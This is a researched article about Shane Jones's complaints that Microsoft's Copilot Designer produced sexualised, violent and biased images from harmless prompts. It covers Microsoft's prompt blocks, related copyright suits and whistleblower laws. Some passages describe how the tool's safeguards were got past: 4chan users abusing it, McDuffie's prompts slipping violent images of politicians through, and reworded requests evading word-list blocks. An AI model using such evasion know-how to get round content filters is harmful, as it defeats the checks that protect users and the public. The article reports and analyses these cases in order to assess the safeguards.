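In May 2026, a federal judge in California let the MiniMax case proceed. According to *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the studios' lawyers had generated sample images themselves. The judge found these enough to make it plausible that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". Images made by a critic, as Jones's and Piltch's were, can therefore help a copyright case proceed, though showing that a claim is plausible falls far short of proving it. The studios also sought to hold MiniMax responsible for its users' infringement, relying on advertisements in which it had featured their characters. Jones did not accuse Microsoft of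 advertising Copilot Designer that way.

The Midjourney case may narrow that route. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reported that Midjourney argued in July that the contributory infringement claim must now fail because there was no evidence it had encouraged users to copy protected material. The studios replied that companies could still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

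The judge had not ruled on Midjourney's motion by mid-October, when PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) described a separate order. Under that order, Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a full copy of the image and video data behind several generations of its models. They will be able to search that data for the films and characters, whereas Jones could only guess at DALL·E 3's training data from the images it generated.

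### Had nobody else noticed?

Mark Beccue, an AI analyst, told TechTarget that he doubted Jones's account because "nobody else is saying anything about seeing this issue". By contrast, several people had quickly reported Gemini's inaccurate historical pictures.

Other people had reported harmful images from Microsoft's tool. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) described how 4chan users were abusing the tool within days of its move to DALL·E 3, and counted 254 posts on one message board that mentioned the tool's web address. OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023) collected news stories from the same week. However, these users had set out to make offensive pictures, so their results don't confirm that harmless prompts were risky.

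Beccue's doubt applies more strongly to the "car accident" example. Apart from Jones's account, the clearest support for it was OpenAI's admission that an early version of DALL·E 3 had sexualised people unprompted. Still, users could easily have missed a real problem. If one in 50 "car accident" pictures contained a sexualised woman (an invented rate), someone who made ten pictures would have about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need about 150 pictures, more than most people would make, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one sexualised woman. Beccue thought Jones's findings were consistent with a wider flaw in image generators, and he was interested to see whether the public would find the same thing.

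TechTarget also quoted two people who sided with Jones. Tinglong Dai, a business professor at Johns Hopkins University, considered the concerns valid. Davi Ottenheimer, an executive at the startup Inrupt, said Jones had gone outside the company because Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team. Neither reported testing the tool, so their support adds little to the evidence.

Axios raised a different doubt. It said that some of the results seemed less dangerous than others and that many such images were easy to find on social media and in search engines. This objection is fair for the prompt "teenagers 420 party", and Jones's FTC letter had listed underage drinking and conspiracy theories together without ranking them by seriousness. But the availability of an image elsewhere matters much less when the user did not ask for it, as with the prompt "car accident".

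## The prompt blocks and what became of Jones's requests

On Friday 8 March 2024, two days after Jones sent his letters, CNBC reported that Copilot Designer had started refusing several prompts. Users who typed "pro choice", "pro life" or "four twenty" now saw a message that the request "may conflict with our content policy", according to Neowin, and a warning that repeated violations could bring "automatic suspension of your access". The tool also refused requests for images of teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles. The South African technology site Stuff confirmed the first three refusals with its own test in *Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts* (2024), published on 11 March.

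Microsoft told CNBC that it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place" to strengthen its filters and "mitigate misuse of the system". "Misuse" poorly describes typing "pro choice", since Jones complained about what the tool added to such requests.

Microsoft did not confirm that Jones had prompted the change, but a link is likely. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported on 7 March, relying on CNBC, that his prompts still worked. The choice of phrases is better evidence than the dates, because a routine tightening of the filters is unlikely to have singled out "pro choice" and "four twenty" that week. Publicity may have mattered more than the letters, because Jones had given colleagues the "pro choice" example three weeks earlier, and "car accident", the only prompt in his FTC letter, still produced images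 after the change.

### How a prompt block works and fails

A prompt block stops some requests from reaching DALL·E 3 but does not change the model. If DALL·E 3 associated "pro choice" with demons and infants on 6 March, it still did on 8 March, and a similar phrase that the block missed could produce the same pictures. Microsoft still had good reason to start with a block, because a company can add a phrase to a list within hours, while retraining an image model takes much longer.

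The refusal messages suggest that Microsoft used at least two kinds of block. In Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*, a request for "an image of a pro choice person" produced a message about words that "may be automatically blocked", which suggests a list of blocked words. CNBC's request for children with assault rifles received an apology citing "my ethical principles and Microsoft's policies", which seems to be a refusal by the chatbot's language model. A language model can recognise the same idea in many wordings, so it is better suited than a list to blocking requests like the rifle prompt. Microsoft did not explain either mechanism.

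Copilot refused neutral requests for both a "pro choice person" and a "pro life person". The message included the caveat that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake". The threat of suspension made such mistakes more serious, because an automatic system could take a user trying several harmless wordings for someone attacking the filters. The accounts of CNBC's report mention only the warning, so it is unclear whether Microsoft suspended anyone for typing these phrases.

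Blocking both phrases treated the two sides of the abortion debate alike. It also stopped outsiders from checking whether the model did.

### What still got through

CNBC's tests after the blocks gave the best independent support for Jones's main example. The prompt "automobile accident", which mentions neither women nor clothing, produced "women in revealing, lacy clothing, sitting atop beat-up cars", according to a CNBC passage quoted by Windows Central. Jones had described getting almost exactly the same result from "car accident".

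Windows Central then tried the same subject. Copilot refused one wording and accepted another with the same meaning, and none of the resulting images contained women in lacy clothing. The two outlets' results are compatible, since an occasional failure can easily be absent from a small batch, and neither article gave a count.

The bloody crash images are weaker evidence. CNBC found that the prompt "car accident" could still produce pools of blood and bodies with "mutated faces". But blood is to be expected in a car accident, and Windows Central asked whether such an image was any different from a film showing the same thing. The faces may have been drawing errors, which were common in image generators at the time. CNBC also got a picture of Elsa in front of wrecked buildings, so the new blocks did not stop Designer from drawing Disney characters.

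Piltch's later test showed that the change did little for prompts Microsoft had not blocked. He had sent some of his "Jewish boss" images to Microsoft's PR agency, which replied that the company was investigating. A month later, he reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft's Copilot image tool generates ugly Jewish stereotypes* that the phrase still almost always produced cartoonish religious Jews, sometimes with piles of money. Microsoft was right not to block the phrase, but it evidently had not found another remedy that worked.

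Nover described a cycle in which people discover the worst a generator can do, the company tightens its rules, and users look for new limits to push. This cycle fits the 4chan contests well, but not the prompt "automobile accident".

### Google's broader response

In late February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after users posted historically inaccurate pictures, including a non-white Nazi soldier and a female pope. The Decoder wrote that Google had taken its image generator "offline", but Axios and Tom's Hardware reported that Google had suspended only images of people.

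Google paused all pictures of people, while Microsoft blocked particular prompts. A similar pause at Microsoft would have stopped the sexualised women, the armed teenagers and the "Jewish boss" images. The prompt "car accident" doesn't mention a person, so Microsoft would have had to check the finished pictures to catch any people in them. The pause would have done little about a Snow White vape, and it would also have blocked every harmless picture of a person.

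Jones admired Google's openness as well as its speed. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, he noted that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, had addressed the problem in a memo to employees. Microsoft's statement about its filters acknowledged no particular failure. Google had less reason to doubt that it had a problem, since many users had posted examples, whereas Microsoft faced complaints from one employee and a few journalists. Still, Microsoft could have paused images of people while it measured the problem, a much smaller step than the withdrawal Jones had proposed.

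### Withdrawal, warnings and the age rating

Microsoft kept the tool available. Journalists were still using it in the days and weeks after the letters, and in November 2025 Microsoft was promoting it under its old name, Bing Image Creator.

The March changes also left out the product warning that Jones had wanted. The new messages warned users about their own conduct and appeared only after a refusal, so a parent whose child typed "automobile accident" and got an image would have seen no message.

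Neowin, Stuff, Windows Central and The Decoder described the March changes without mentioning a new age rating for the Android app, which suggests that Microsoft did not announce one that week. Their coverage does not show whether the company changed the rating later.

### The FTC and Microsoft's board

The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter, but there is no known public record of the agency acting on it, whether by warning parents and teachers or by investigating the tool. The agency may have made private enquiries.

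The FTC later opened an antitrust investigation into Microsoft, which should not count as a response to Jones. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that the agency was examining whether Microsoft illegally monopolised parts of the business computing market, including with Copilot. The agency had sent formal demands for information to at least half a dozen competitors, asking about licensing and other business practices. Bloomberg Government learned of the demands from anonymous sources because the investigation was confidential, which is a good reason not to read much into the FTC's silence about Jones's letter.

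There is also no known public record of Microsoft's board committee opening either of the investigations or the review of incident reporting that Jones requested. The directors may have commissioned this work without announcing it, but any conclusions they reached about the deleted LinkedIn letter or the marketing are not publicly known.

### Incident reporting and the replacement of DALL·E 3

The Decoder reported that in December 2023 the artist Josh McDuffie showed that certain prompts could get violent images of politicians past Copilot Designer's safeguards. He said he had been reporting the problem to Microsoft for weeks without a response. Unlike the prompt "car accident", his prompts were meant to evade the safeguards, but his experience suggests that people outside the company also had trouble, as Jones did, reaching someone who would act.

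Microsoft later widened the remit of its security response centre and added a channel for employees' concerns, which partly met Jones's requests. It is unclear from these changes whether Microsoft now tracks each AI report until someone resolves it, or whether the Office of Responsible AI forwards reports to the engineers responsible for a product.

The models behind the image tool have changed more visibly. A 4 November 2025 update to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* announced that Bing Image Creator now offered the company's own model, MAI Image 1, alongside DALL·E 3 and OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. Its successor began rolling out in Copilot and Bing Image Creator in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 2*. The Next Web's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026) reported that Microsoft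 had relied almost entirely on OpenAI's models for images a year earlier.

Microsoft therefore became less dependent on DALL·E 3, although it still offered the model in November 2025. Neither announcement presented the new models as a response to complaints like Jones's. The new models may no longer add half-dressed women to pictures of car crashes, or they may have picked up a similar tendency from their own training data. Finding out would require the kind of tests that Jones's claim needed in 2024. Microsoft is clearly responsible, however, for harmful pictures that its own models produce, and it cannot refer people who report them to OpenAI.

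### Would newer whistleblower laws cover Jones?

In his January 2024 letter to elected officials, Jones had asked for a government system for reporting and tracking AI risks, and for protection from retaliation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some AI employees who raise safety concerns, but it would almost certainly not have covered his complaint.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known examples as of 26 January 2026. The law also covers only employment governed by California law, and Jones probably worked in Washington, since he wrote to that state's senators as his own representatives.

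Jones would not have qualified for the special whistleblower protection even if he had worked for a frontier developer in California. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* limits it to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A "catastrophic risk" must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A sexualised picture that appears without warning does not come close to meeting this definition, however many children see it.

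San Francisco Public Press's *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* criticised late changes that left many job roles without protection. Restoring the broader early wording would have helped someone like Jones, who tested the tool outside his official job, but the law still would not have covered the kind of harm he reported.

California's older whistleblower law might have protected Jones better. It covers any employee who tells the government or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. If Jones had worked in California and reported Microsoft's marketing as illegal deception, he would have had a plausible claim to protection. His FTC letter came close to that accusation but didn't name a law that Microsoft had broken.

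SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to offer a reporting process much like the one Jones wanted at Microsoft. According to FindLaw's text of the law, the process must include anonymous reports, monthly updates to the person reporting, and quarterly briefings for officers and directors. Under such a process, Microsoft would have had to answer Jones regularly, but the law requires the process only for catastrophic risks and violations of the law's safety and transparency rules.

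The proposed federal law fits much better. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, would cover employees and contractors in any state and has no computing threshold. It would protect reports of an "AI violation", meaning either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

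Jones could have tried either route. He had argued that the images could damage children's mental health, but a court might not consider an occasional picture of a woman in underwear a substantial danger. The marketing complaint looks stronger, because federal law prohibits deceptive advertising and the bill requires only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as one of good faith. The bill's wording is a little stricter, since a person can sincerely hold an unreasonable belief.

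The bill exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map software. Microsoft might argue that this exception covers Copilot Designer, but the tool's whole purpose was to generate images with AI.

Protection would also depend on whom he told:

| Jones's disclosure | Would the federal bill protect a report to this recipient? |
|---|---|
| Managers and Report It Now, December 2023 | Yes for managers, probably for the security team |
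| OpenAI's website, December 2023 | No |
| LinkedIn letter, December 2023 | No |
| Members of Congress, January 2024 | Yes |
| Internal Viva Engage post, February 2024 | Unclear, because the audience went beyond people able to act |
| FTC, March 2024 | Yes |
| Microsoft's board, March 2024 | Probably, if directors count as working for the company |
| CNBC, March 2024 | No |

The bill would not clearly have helped with Jones's most specific grievance, the demand that he delete his LinkedIn letter. It prohibits employers from punishing people for protected reports, and a public post is not on its list of those reports. An employee who suffered retaliation for a protected report could complain to the Labor Department, and go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won could get the job back with double the lost pay. Jones did not report in his letters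 that Microsoft had dismissed or demoted him.

Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) reported in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, giving the proposal its best chance of a vote. The law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law on 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That act deals with intimate images published without consent, so it is more relevant to the Taylor Swift images than to Jones's position as an employee.

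Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would create the public tracking system Jones had asked for. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office, but the "car accident" images would not qualify. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue outside government, lists his complaint as *Incident 654*, with one report attached.
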